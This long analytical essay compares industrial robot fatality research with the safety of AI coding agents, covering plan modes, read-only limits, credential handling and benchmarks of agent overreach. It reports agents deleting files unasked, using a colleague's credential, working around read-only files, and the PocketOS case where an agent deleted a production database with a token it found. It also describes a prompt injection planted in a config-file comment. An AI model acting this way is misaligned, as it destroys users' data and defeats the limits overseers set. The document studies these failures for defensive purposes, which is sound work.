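Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. The search found 41 deaths. In 32 of them (78%), the robot made direct contact with the person while moving under its own power. The descriptions mentioned maintenance in 24 cases and specified the kind in 17, of which 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

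The census has no separate code for robots, so the search could have missed deaths described in other words. Maintenance appeared in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that, but better descriptions may explain this apparent trend. The census greatly expanded the space for descriptions from 2011, and the share of descriptions that included the type of robot rose from 53% to 91% between the two periods.

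As with the GitHub incidents, the study has no denominator, and here the choice of denominator could reverse the result. Suppose, using invented figures, that robots spend 2% of their hours under maintenance, always with a person in reach, and that someone is in reach for 1% of the remaining hours. Deaths would then be about 70 times more frequent during maintenance per hour of robot time, but about 1.4 times more frequent outside maintenance per hour with a person in reach. A factory could use the first comparison to see when its deaths are likely to happen, while the second suggests that maintenance is risky mainly because it brings people close to the machine.

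OSHA also says, citing studies from Sweden and Japan, that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during installation, testing, programming and maintenance. The older OSHA chapter, which relies on a 1992 standard, contains nearly the same statement, so the studies are decades old.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) classified 369 Korean accidents from 2009 to 2019 using government statistics and investigation reports. 46% happened during operation, 43% during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The typical accidents during operation involved a person doing an abnormal job while the robot was in its normal mode, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. The Korean data therefore disagree less with the other records than they first seem to.

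The two US deaths that Etherton and Collins describe fit the same pattern. In 1984, a worker entered a die-casting robot's area while it was running, presumably to clear scrap metal from the floor. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole that the company had installed to keep the arm from swinging into the aisle. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, and his colleagues took about 30 minutes to free him. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. The second worker, who died in 1986, had nine years of experience with his system. The robot that killed him had hit him on the head ten months earlier. After that first accident, the company added a gate with an interlock and told him again to stop the robot before going in.

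Both installations had an interlocked gate, but a person could enter through other openings without stopping the robot. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert that the US workplace-safety research institute issued after the first death, recommended backing up the gate with light curtains, motion sensors or floor sensors that stop the robot whenever a worker crosses the barrier. After the second death, the company closed the gaps in the fence and added a time limit that cuts the robot's power if a programmed movement stalls or takes too long.

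People also misjudge whether a stationary robot is active. Guo, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents*, coded the mistakes in 262 accident reports. The most common combination was that the worker had not locked out the power and the robot had no means of detecting the worker. Often the worker had also thought the robot was inactive when it was not, since a robot waiting for its next part can look the same as one without power. The study does not independently confirm the Korean results, because 200 of its reports came from Lee and colleagues' collection.

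OSHA describes a case in which only a dirty reflector on a light-beam sensor was keeping a robot stopped. A service worker who was there to fix the fault cleaned the reflector while the system was in automatic mode. The sensor then sent the signal the robot needed to continue, and the robot resumed its path and hit the worker.

### Handing an object to a person

Some tasks require contact. When a robot passes someone a tool, both of them hold it for a moment. If the robot lets go too early, the tool falls, and if it lets go too late, the two pull against each other. The robot should release the tool only when it senses that the receiver is carrying the load, rather than after a fixed time, because people take hold at different speeds.

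A force sensor in the robot's wrist can measure this. If a tool has mass $m$ and both sides hold it still, the robot's share of the weight is

$$F_{\text{robot}} = mg - F_{\text{person}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A 2 kg drill weighs 19.6 newtons. The sensor reads 19.6 while the robot carries the drill alone, and the reading falls as the person takes the weight. The robot might open its gripper once the reading has stayed below 2 newtons for a fifth of a second (both thresholds are invented), since a brief knock from below would also lower the reading for an instant.

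A low reading is only indirect evidence, because the drill could be resting on the edge of a table. The robot can also loosen its grip slightly and check whether the drill starts to slip, and a camera can confirm that a hand is around it. The robot should keep holding the drill until these checks pass. An automated car that returns control to its driver has a similar problem, because the driver may not have taken control when the car offered it.

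### Robots that plan with language models

An ordinary industrial robot repeats a tested program. A robot directed by a language model works out its own steps from an instruction such as "wash the butter knife", so its designers cannot test every sequence in advance. Many of these robots are meant for homes, where ISO 10218 doesn't apply. CEN lists consumer products and places open to the public among the standard's exclusions.

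*SafeMind* (2025) proposes checking the model's decisions at several points. Its system, SafeMindAgent, has a planner and a component that turns the plan into actions, with three safety checks around them. The task check looks up rules relevant to the instruction, such as keeping electrical devices away from water. The plan check compares each planned step with what the robot's camera shows. The action check reviews the finished list of actions and sends it back for correction if it breaks a rule. If the instruction is "turn on the microwave", the task check may find nothing wrong, but the plan check could detect a cat inside.

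The researchers tested the system on four kinds of problem, adding one check at a time. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent broke no safety rule:

| Checks in use | Dangerous instruction | Dangerous surroundings | Steps needing a safe order | Explicit safety rule in the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | 37.2 | 54.5 | 77.6 |
| Task | 42.4 | 56.1 | 72.6 | 77.8 |
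| Task and plan | 56.9 | 72.6 | 76.4 | 78.5 |
| Task, plan and action | 58.1 | 72.8 | 78.5 | 92.5 |

The action check mattered most for explicit rules, many of which set a time limit, such as pouring oil into the pan within two steps of switching on the stove. Its effect elsewhere was small partly because it was added after the other checks, which had already caught many of the errors. SafeMindAgent was safe in 71.9% of cases overall, compared with 47.4% for the best of five other agent designs using the same model, GPT-4o. It also completed 93.8% of its tasks, so it wasn't safe just because it refused everything.

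These checks all happen before the robot moves, so they are stages of a decision rather than modes of operation. The main test used generated images rather than a moving robot, and another language model judged the answers. The results also depended on the list of rules, which the researchers derived from 300 of the benchmark's own tasks that they excluded from the test. When all the rules came from the ordering problems, the safety rate for dangerous instructions was 32.4%, compared with 56.2% for a mixed list. A check that lets through more than a quarter of the test hazards clearly can't replace an interlocked gate, although a benchmark score and a failure rate per hour are different measures.

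In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that recognises a hazard will also deal with it. They placed six kinds of hazard in simulated kitchens, such as a phone in the sink where the robot is about to wash a knife. In one test, the model acted as a safety judge and named any hazard it found. In the other, a separate instance of the same model directed the robot and, in this example, had to remove the phone before continuing.

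Given images and an accurate written description of each scene, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised 92.5% of the hazards in a sample of 100 examples but corrected only 60.1%. With images alone, it recognised 52.5% and corrected 33.1%. The gap between recognition and correction was wider for the open models. Qwen 3 VL 32B recognised 57.2% of hazards and corrected 19.7%, even though it chose the expected next action 80.7% of the time when there was no hazard. Most of the wrong actions continued the household task, so the models seem to have prioritised finishing it over correcting the hazard.

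The scoring explains part of the gap. To get credit for a correction, a model had to choose one particular action and label it as removing a hazard, which is harder than describing the danger. The recognition scores also leave out false alarms. Nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had not placed any, so a robot that acted on every warning would keep interrupting its work.

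Torres-Fonseca and colleagues then gave the robot's model the findings of a separate safety judge. Qwen 3 VL 32B's correction rate rose from 19.7% to 32.5%. The rate for misused appliances rose from 0.7% to 71.1%, but the rate for fire hazards, such as a stove left on, fell from 71.2% to 43.7%. Giving the model the warning as text was evidently not enough. When the robot finds a hazard during exploration, the control software could instead block the action that the hazard makes dangerous. In the sink example, the software would not turn on the tap until the phone was out.

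### What carries over to software agents

The most useful idea to borrow from robotics is that something other than the agent should enforce the mode. A read-only login during inspection protects a database from the agent roughly as the fence protects people from a robot. In lockout, each person servicing a machine puts their own padlock on the power switch, and nobody can restore the power until every padlock is off. Similarly, before the staging agent deletes the old database, every team whose programs might use it could place a hold on the deletion that only that team can remove.

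Such limits can have gaps, like the fences with openings. A harness that blocks the agent's "delete database" tool but leaves it a general command line is like an interlocked gate with a gap beside it. Dantas and colleagues found that agents turned to other unsafe routes when a system blocked their actions, which suggests that they would use the command line instead.

Non-routine work looks dangerous in both fields. The GitHub incidents clustered in bug fixing and configuration, much as robot deaths clustered in maintenance, although neither set of records gives incident rates. An accident like the light-beam one could plausibly happen in software. If an automatic data transfer has paused because a health check is failing, an agent that repairs the check may unintentionally restart the transfer. An agent should therefore find out what is waiting on a fault before fixing it.

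But software has no natural equivalent of the fence. A robot arm has a limited reach, while an agent with network access can send an email anywhere in the world. The damage it can do depends on its permissions, which are harder to see than a line painted on the floor.

Slowing an agent down doesn't help in the same way either. The separation formula works because a robot has to travel before it can hit anyone, and at a lower speed there is more time to stop it. An agent can delete a database with one command, however slowly it works. A delay helps only if someone uses it to check the action before the commit point. Smaller batches are a closer match to reduced speed, because an agent that deletes ten records and then waits for a check can destroy at most ten before someone notices the mistake.

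A robot's mode is clear because a person has set it, and it usually stays the same for a long time. Control software may be able to infer the phase of a task from a robot's sensors, but the factory rules don't depend on that. Software agents rarely have a mode switch, and the coding agents that Liu and colleagues studied changed phase about seven times per run on average. If a person had to set the mode for each change, they would probably soon do it without checking whether it was right.

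## Exploring before acting

Plan mode, in which an agent explores and proposes changes before it may edit anything, is the closest thing software agents have to a robot's mode switch. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) compared five tools with a plan mode in June 2026. All five gave the agent read-only access while it planned and let the user switch the mode on and off. How much protection this gives depends on what counts as reading, whether anything enforces the limit, and what the agent may do once the mode ends.

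### How plan modes work

In Claude Code, a user turns on plan mode with a keystroke or a command. The harness blocks edits to the source code, but according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can still run shell commands to explore. Shell commands are harder to limit because they can delete files as well as list them. Where Anthropic's classifier is available, it reviews these commands by default. Otherwise, the harness runs a fixed set of read-only commands without asking and asks the user before running any others.

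Asking Claude in the chat to change the mode has no effect. The user has to press the key again or approve the plan in one of two ways. With the first, the agent continues in auto mode, where the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. With the second, the user reviews each edit. If the user started the session with the option to bypass permission checks, the first choice turns off almost all further prompts. Approving the same plan can therefore give the agent very different permissions.

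Neither choice limits the agent to the steps in the plan. The classifier should block actions that go beyond the request, but it relies on a model's judgement rather than a list of permitted steps. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) warns that approving a plan is "not blanket permission for any method" and advises users to check which mode they are about to enter.

Other tools set the boundary between exploring and acting differently. The table compares Claude Code with four of them, using the sources in parentheses: OpenAI's coding agent Codex (*Agent approvals & security*), Snowflake's data platform agent (*Agent mode and Plan mode*), Continue's coding assistant (*What is Plan mode?*), and AgentScope, a framework for building agents (*plan mode*).

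| Tool | What the agent can do without changing anything | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Read files and run reviewed shell commands | Clicks and typing in a connected browser |
| Codex, read-only mode | Read files and answer questions; edits, commands and network access need approval | Hostile text in web search results |
| Snowflake | Run SELECT, SHOW and DESCRIBE queries and read-only commands | SELECT queries that call functions with side effects |
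| Continue | Read and search files, fetch web pages, use every connected external tool | External tools that can write |
| AgentScope | Use read-only tools and write the plan | Subagents, which do not inherit the limit |

Tools also differ in how planning mode ends. In Cursor, another coding tool, the user clicks a button to build the plan, according to Cursor's *Plan Mode*. In AgentScope, all tools become available once the user confirms. Docker's *Session Plan Tool* describes a function that an agent calls when its plan is complete. The function checks that a plan exists and reports that it is ready for review, but the surrounding application has to ask for approval. A developer who overlooked this could build an agent that goes from planning to executing without approval.

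### Instructions and enforced limits

A plan mode can rely on instructions, on limits that the harness enforces, or on both. When Kumar and colleagues built a plan mode for Microsoft Excel, their early experiments gave one agent the instructions for both planning and executing, and it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while planning. They replaced it with two agents. The planning agent has no editing tools, so it can't change the spreadsheet even if it misunderstands its instructions.

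Some developers plan without using a plan mode. Ronacher (2025) has his agent ask clarifying questions, answers them in a text editor, and revises a shared plan file until he is fairly happy with it. This may produce an equally good plan, but unless the harness also restricts the agent's tools, only the agent's compliance with instructions keeps it from editing code before the plan is ready.

The same product can switch between the two kinds of limit. When the user has made permission bypassing available in a Claude Code session, Claude Code no longer blocks edits during planning, and most commands run without a classifier check or a permission prompt. Plan mode is then mainly an instruction to the model, although the user sees the same label.

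Enforced limits also differ in strength. Hiding the editing tool does not prevent edits if the agent keeps a general command line. Codex narrows that gap by having the operating system enforce a sandbox, which limits what commands can reach. Claude Code has an optional sandbox of this kind that covers commands and any programs they start. But Soldani points out that it leaves some things uncovered, such as external tool servers running on the same computer, which keep the user's full access.

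### What a read-only limit leaves open

An agent can do harm through a request that looks like reading. If it fetches a web page whose address ends in a customer's account number, the site's owner receives the number, even if the page does not exist. Opening a link can also change something, such as by cancelling a subscription. Browser use is harder to control because a click can do almost anything. Claude Code's documented prompts for browser use during planning cover recording the screen and opening a new tab, but not clicking or typing. An agent that is supposed to be planning could therefore press "Delete" on an administration page.

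Reading also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A read-only limit stops the agent from acting on them immediately, but they can still shape the plan. Suppose an attacker adds a comment to a configuration file, claiming that company policy requires sending a copy of the customer table to an outside archive before any deletion. The agent might add this sensible-looking step to its plan, and the administrator might approve it. By default, Codex searches a stored index of web pages rather than live ones, which makes it harder for an attacker to place text there at short notice. OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

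Credentials are also a problem, because an agent can read a password without changing any file. The agent in the GitHub incident described earlier read credentials and then sent them to an outside service. A credential was also central to the PocketOS database deletion, covered in the next section. Soldani recommends rules that prevent the agent from opening the files where developers usually keep passwords and keys. Claude Code's sandbox can also show a command a placeholder instead of the real credential and insert the real value only in requests to approved sites, so the agent can use the credential on those sites without seeing it.

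OpenAI's cloud version of Codex lets a setup stage use credentials to install software, then removes them before the agent starts work. This is a stronger protection than asking the agent to ignore them, but it only suits tasks in which the agent doesn't need to log in to anything later.

What the agent reads while exploring usually stays in its context when it begins to execute. Using separate agents does not necessarily solve this. In the Excel prototype, the planning and executing agents share the full conversation history, so anything one has read is available to the other. For a similar reason, SafetyDrift's measure of data exposure never decreases. Claude Code optionally lets users clear the planning context when they approve a plan. This removes a password from the context, unless the agent has copied it into the plan, but it also removes everything else the agent learned and did not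 write down.

### Which reads need a check

Agents read constantly, so checking every read would require a great many checks. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, measured what happens when a checker ignores the safest reads. Before the agent starts, a language model uses the user's request and the available tools to list the tool calls the task should need, with their inputs and order. Ordinary code then compares each of the agent's calls with this list and flags any that do not fit.

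Shavit sorted 69 tools by hand. Of these, 44 were local reads, which look up the user's own mail, files, calendar or similar data and have no outside effect. Another 24 were writes or outward actions, and one, which fetches web pages, was an external read. He then replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. Without a defence, 45.7% of the attacks on the 76 test tasks succeeded.

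| Calls the checker ignores | Harmless calls flagged | Harmless tasks with a flag | Attacks missed at the harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Local reads | 13.9% | 31.6% | 2.0% |
| Local reads and web-page fetches | 8.6% | 26.8% | 5.8% |

Ignoring local reads nearly halved the false alarms on individual calls without letting more attacks through. Also ignoring web-page fetches, which come from one ambiguous tool out of 69, almost tripled the share of missed attacks.

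Exempting local reads could hardly affect the 2.0% figure, because Shavit defined the harmful step as the first malicious call that is not a local read. When he counted from the first malicious call of any kind, the share missed rose from 3.3% to 11.4%. However, nearly every successful attack needed a write or an outside request at some point, where the checker could still catch it. Only two successful attacks in the test set had no labelled step of that kind.

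The recorded runs come from a 2024 version of GPT-4o. In a small live trial with GPT-5.2, the agent followed none of the 20 planted instructions, so the figures probably overstate how many attacks would succeed against a current agent. An attacker might also adapt to the exemption. The classification is based on a tool's effects, not the sensitivity of the data, so a tool that reads a password file would count as a local read. Unrestricted local reads are therefore safe only if another safeguard keeps credentials out of the agent's reach.

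### Reading too little

Each added restriction on reading makes the agent more likely to act on a guess. Agents sometimes do this even when they are free to read. *SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents small, precise tasks, such as completing one function, deleting one file or running a test, and recorded whatever else they did. It tested ten combinations of agent software and model on 1,000 cases each. The table gives the range across all ten, with the result for Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in brackets.

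| Problem | Writing code | Managing files | Running or testing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read too few or too many files | 21.7–33.3% (23.0%) | 18.5–67.5% (18.5%) | 51.0–98.5% (73.5%) |
| Changed an existing file without being asked | 0–3.2% (1.0%) | 0–21.5% (8.0%) | 0–30.0% (8.5%) |
| Deleted a file without being asked | 0–0.5% (0%) | 3.5–24.0% (12.0%) | 0–3.5% (0%) |
| Changed the computing environment unnecessarily | 0–10.0% (9.8%) | 1.0–15.5% (11.0%) | 0.5–53.0% (28.0%) |

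Do and colleagues conclude that agents act before reading what they depend on, and their own inspection of the runs supports this. In one kind of task, they put a file from an unrelated project into a folder and asked the agent to remove whatever did not belong. Some agents deleted the wrong file without first checking which files the code used. An agent that must identify the right staging database could make the same mistake.

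The 98.5% figure combines two opposite errors, reading too little and reading too much, so it is not the share of agents that failed to read. An agent that opened one unnecessary file counts the same as one that opened none, and the published rates do not separate the two. Some other figures also sound worse than they are. In code-writing tasks, up to 59.3% of runs altered text they should have left alone, but that measure covers only the written description inside the function.

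The figures for environmental changes are the least certain. The language model that judged them agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of a 200-run sample, but Cohen's kappa was −0.01, no better than chance. The researchers attribute this mismatch to how rarely such changes occurred in most tasks, since a judge that almost always answers "no" will usually be right. There is therefore little evidence that the judge can identify the changes that did occur.

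The study also compared several remedies, using Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agent programs, smolagents and OpenHands. Written rules telling the agents to inspect the relevant files first reduced reading errors from 52.2% to 39.3% in smolagents and from 59.9% to 56.1% in OpenHands. But task failures rose from 32.1% to 44.0% in smolagents and from 40.1% to 46.9% in OpenHands. Enforced limits on which files the agents could change left reading errors at 56.8% and 57.8%, as expected, because blocking bad edits doesn't make an agent look anything up.

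The best results came from combining rules with purpose-built tools, such as one that lists every file that uses a given function, and giving the agent only those relevant to the task. Reading errors fell to 20.7% and 43.5%. Such tools can create false confidence, though. One of them returned only direct dependencies, and agents sometimes treated its list as complete.

### What people catch in a plan

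Exploration should also give a person the chance to correct the agent before it acts. Kumar and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with 24 people who used spreadsheets regularly. Each person did one task with the plan mode and a similar one with an agent that started editing at once. Half the participants created a budget and a schedule, and the others used supplied data to choose a film and a holiday.

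Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan they saw, and just two edited it directly. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and 44% of their requirements came from those answers, compared with about 8% that came after they saw the plan. With planning, 14% of requirements appeared only after the agent had edited the workbook, compared with 41% without planning.

Planning took longer, averaging 10.4 minutes and 5.3 conversation turns rather than 8.8 minutes and 3.6 turns. It used less computation, generating about 11,000 tokens instead of 17,000. Participants mostly preferred planning, but the finished workbooks were similar, and almost everyone was satisfied with both.

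The researchers did not plant any errors, so the study does not show how well people spot a dangerous step, and the participants who changed nothing may have had nothing to correct. The tasks were also low-risk, and someone whose database was at risk would probably read more carefully than someone planning a budget. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a user who approves a plan has checked it. If a fact matters, the agent should ask about it directly rather than leave it as an assumption in the plan.

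### Requirements for the staging database

While it explores, the staging agent should be able to read local information without asking for approval. It needs the list of tables, the record of recent connections and the company's configuration files. An approval prompt for each would slow it down and encourage it to guess. With the read-only login suggested earlier, the database blocks any changes the agent tries to make. The login can also exclude customers' records, since the agent doesn't need them to find out whether anyone still uses the database.

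Requests that leave the company's systems need much stricter limits. The harness can block them by default and let the administrator approve a particular page, such as the database maker's manual. It should treat any call to an unclassified connected tool as a write, and give any subagent the same limits as the agent that started it.

Besides withholding the deletion login, the harness should block access to files likely to contain other passwords. If the agent finds a working password anyway, it should report the location without repeating the password. The administrator can then replace the password before execution starts, so the old one won't work even if it remains in the agent's context.

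Before leaving the phase, the agent should produce a record of what it checked, including what it could not establish. An invented example might look like this:

| What must be true | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| This is the old staging database | Its identifier matches the administrator's request | Confirmed |
| No program still uses it | The 30-day log contains no connections | Confirmed for 30 days only |
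| No quarterly job needs it | The log does not go back far enough | Open: ask the finance team |
| The company can restore it | A backup file from yesterday exists | Open: nobody has tested it |

A plan that said only "confirmed that the database is unused" would omit the third row. The record shows the administrator that the agent checked one month and that a quarterly report might still fail. The harness should withhold the deletion login until someone has resolved each open item or explicitly accepted the risk. Each entry also needs a timestamp, because a program could connect an hour after the agent read the log.

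## Executing changes that may be irreversible

Once someone has resolved the open items, the harness can give the staging agent its deletion login. The agent can then delete the database with one command, which is safe only if six conditions hold.

| Part of the action | What has to be right | How an error could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | The agent does the kind of thing the user wanted | By "retire" the administrator meant "switch off and keep" |
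| Target | The command affects the object the user meant | Two databases have similar names, and the agent picks the wrong one |
| Scope | The command affects nothing else | Deleting the database also deletes the backups stored with it |
| Authority | The user has allowed this action, with this access | The agent uses a password it found in another team's file |
| Commit point | The agent knows when the effect becomes final | The agent expects a grace period, but there is none |
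| Recovery | Somebody can restore what the action destroys | The backup exists but won't load |

A user can approve an operation without making clear what it should apply to. For example, an administrator who approves "delete the old staging database" may not know that two databases fit the description. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives similar examples, adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code project. The agent tried to delete every matching branch on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

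### Guessing the target

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when an instruction leaves details open. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 families of software-operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. They based each family on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour.

Each family has 32 versions of the same instruction, which makes 2,208 prompts in total. The wording varies along three axes, while the files, tools and correct action stay the same. Intent clarity has four levels, starting from a fully specified action. Target certainty also has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects. Blast radius has two levels, a contained system or a shared production one.

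After each run, a program compares the system's state before and after, then checks the changes against a list of objects that should have changed and a list of those that should not. The agent's own account of what it did does not affect the score. A run is a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. It is an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object, went outside the permitted scope or used a broader command than necessary. The researchers switched off confirmations, so nobody could stop a mistake.

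They tested three harnesses and three models in five combinations:

| Harness and model | Agent acted | Safe success | Overstepped, share of all runs | Overstepped, share of runs with an action | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
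| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

Ji and colleagues' main result is that agents violated a boundary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The abstract mistakenly gives the first range as a share of all runs, but the introduction describes it correctly, as the rates in the table show. DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps because it acted much more often than the others. When it did act, it was about as error-prone as Haiku in Claude Code.

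Target ambiguity had the largest effect. When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest. The share that hit a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Unclear intent had a smaller effect, reducing the safe share from 50.9% to 29.4%. An agent can often work out what the user wants done when only one object fits the request. If several objects fit, the system may contain nothing that identifies the right one, and the agents tended to pick a plausible candidate.

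The fall to 8.6% is partly due to the scoring, which accepts only one object even when the wording fits several, so an agent that acts on such an instruction can succeed only by luck. It is more worrying that agents still acted in 36.4–81.3% of the runs with the vaguest targets, depending on the configuration, when they could have asked. Even when the target was uniquely named, nearly a third of actions were oversteps, mostly because the agent did more than it needed to.

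Warnings about blast radius barely changed how often agents acted, which was in 65.5% of runs when the wording described a contained system and 64.0% when it described a shared one. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can ask about a missing target, whereas a dangerous setting signals risk but leaves no missing fact to ask about. The test was also fairly weak, because it had only two levels of blast radius and an agent that inspected the system would have found the same objects in both.

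The type of system affected the rate of excessive scope more than the warnings did. The rate was 14.4–37.6% for work on bounded objects such as branches and build files, but 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure. Changing a shared routing rule, for example, affects everything that uses it. A company should therefore set an agent's access according to the system the agent works on, and not rely on the agent to be more careful when a request mentions production.

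These were small or older models, but newer ones also guess. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max on 128 tasks from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). At most 3% of requests that named their target led an agent to propose an action outside the permitted scope, compared with 34–63% of requests that gave only a range of work tickets.

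### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, a Cursor agent reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6 did this while working on a task in the staging environment.

The fullest first-hand account is by PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided, without asking, to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a credential, found an API token in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single deletion request. Within nine seconds, the volume was gone, along with the production data and backups it held. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old, and the next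 morning rental companies could not find bookings for customers who were arriving.

The sources describe the token differently. Crane says he created it to add and remove custom web domains and did not know it could delete volumes. The AI Incident Database describes it as "broadly scoped". In Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that it had access to the whole account and was stored on the user's machine. These descriptions are compatible, so the agent almost certainly used one token, which Crane had made to manage domains but which worked across his entire Railway account.

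Crane and Abdelwahab disagree mainly about whether Crane could have chosen a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens all carried full permissions. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the company did not make the choice obvious. Even those limits might not have helped, because they restrict where a token works but not what it can do there, and a token for managing a live site's domains may need access to production.

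The accounts of the recovery differ because Crane published his about 30 hours after the deletion, before Railway had recovered all the data. The deletion was therefore hard to recover from (R3) rather than irreversible (R4) in Waghmare and Sufi's classification, but neither the agent nor Crane could have known that at the time. Railway also changed its API, which had deleted volumes immediately even though deletions through its website had a 48-hour grace period.

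| Step | Phase | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meets a credential mismatch in staging | Executing the original task | Nothing yet, and asking would have cost little |
| It decides to delete a volume | Transition to a change nobody requested | Operation |
| It doesn't check what the volume contains or who uses it | Exploration that it skipped | Target and scope |
| It searches for a token and finds one | Exploring | Authority |
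| It sends the deletion request | Executing | Commit point: the deletion was immediate |
| It explains itself when Crane asks | Wrapping up | The report came after the damage |
| Crane restores an old copy, and Railway later recovers the data | After the task | Recovery: the ordinary backups were in the same volume |

When Crane questioned the agent, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation fits the events, but a model's later explanation is not a record of what caused its action. The search for the token is easier to establish. A read-only rule would not have prevented that search, but a block on credential files might have.

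Crane says that both Cursor's system instructions and his own project rules warned against destructive actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that a warning in a prompt does not remove any of an agent's capabilities.

### How often agents overreach

Anthropic calls behaviour like this "overeager", because the agent pursues the user's goal but takes steps the user would not approve. One incident cannot show how common it is, and in an artificial test the model may notice that it is being tested and behave better.

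*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) built a more realistic test from 100 real coding sessions, each cut partway through. The agent continued from the cut, while a second model wrote the user's messages and the results of the agent's tool calls. A judge model scored only what the agent did after the cut. In a sample of 90 audits, another judge rated the continuations about as realistic as the original sessions. The full study included 900 audits, covering three models in three situations.

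In the first situation, the user only asked questions, and agents made changes anyway in 6–31% of audits, depending on the model. In the second, the agent's own credential failed while a colleague's was accessible, and agents used the colleague's credential in 1–6% of audits. In the third, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only, and agents tried to get around the restriction in 87–94% of audits.

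The judge rated most of this as minor. The models' average scores ranged from 1.38 to 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten audits scored 1. But a rare disaster would barely change these averages. If one of a model's 300 audits had scored 10 instead of 1, that model's average would have risen by 0.03.

The rate for read-only files may be high partly because agents mistook the error for a broken setting. Lim and Neo therefore repeated those audits with a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Two models stopped completely, but the third broke the rule in 13 of 100 audits. The credential figures may be too low, since in some audits the agent never came across the colleague's credential.

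Other benchmarks also suggest that stating the limits helps. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) removed the statement of what the user had authorised from otherwise identical tasks, and Claude Code's rate of overeager actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that in the same study OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had substantially lower rates than more permissive tools. In *SNARE* (2026), 19.51% of harmless tasks led to unauthorised actions, but the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke such actions, so this is not an estimate for ordinary work.

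### Approval fatigue

Having a person approve each step is the obvious safeguard against overreach, but approval fatigue may weaken it. People who see many harmless requests may stop reading them and eventually approve a dangerous one out of habit. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

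Users can have a high approval rate even if they review every request carefully. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they evidently don't approve everything.

An experiment by Anthropic is stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue.

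However, about 83% of the testers who saw the command early also let it through, before they had much time to tire. Perhaps they did not recognise the danger, or cared little about code in a test environment that wasn't theirs. Showing fewer prompts would solve only part of the problem, so each remaining prompt also has to make the danger obvious.

Many users avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Without an automated check, these users' agents would realistically act unchecked.

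### Classifiers in place of a human approver

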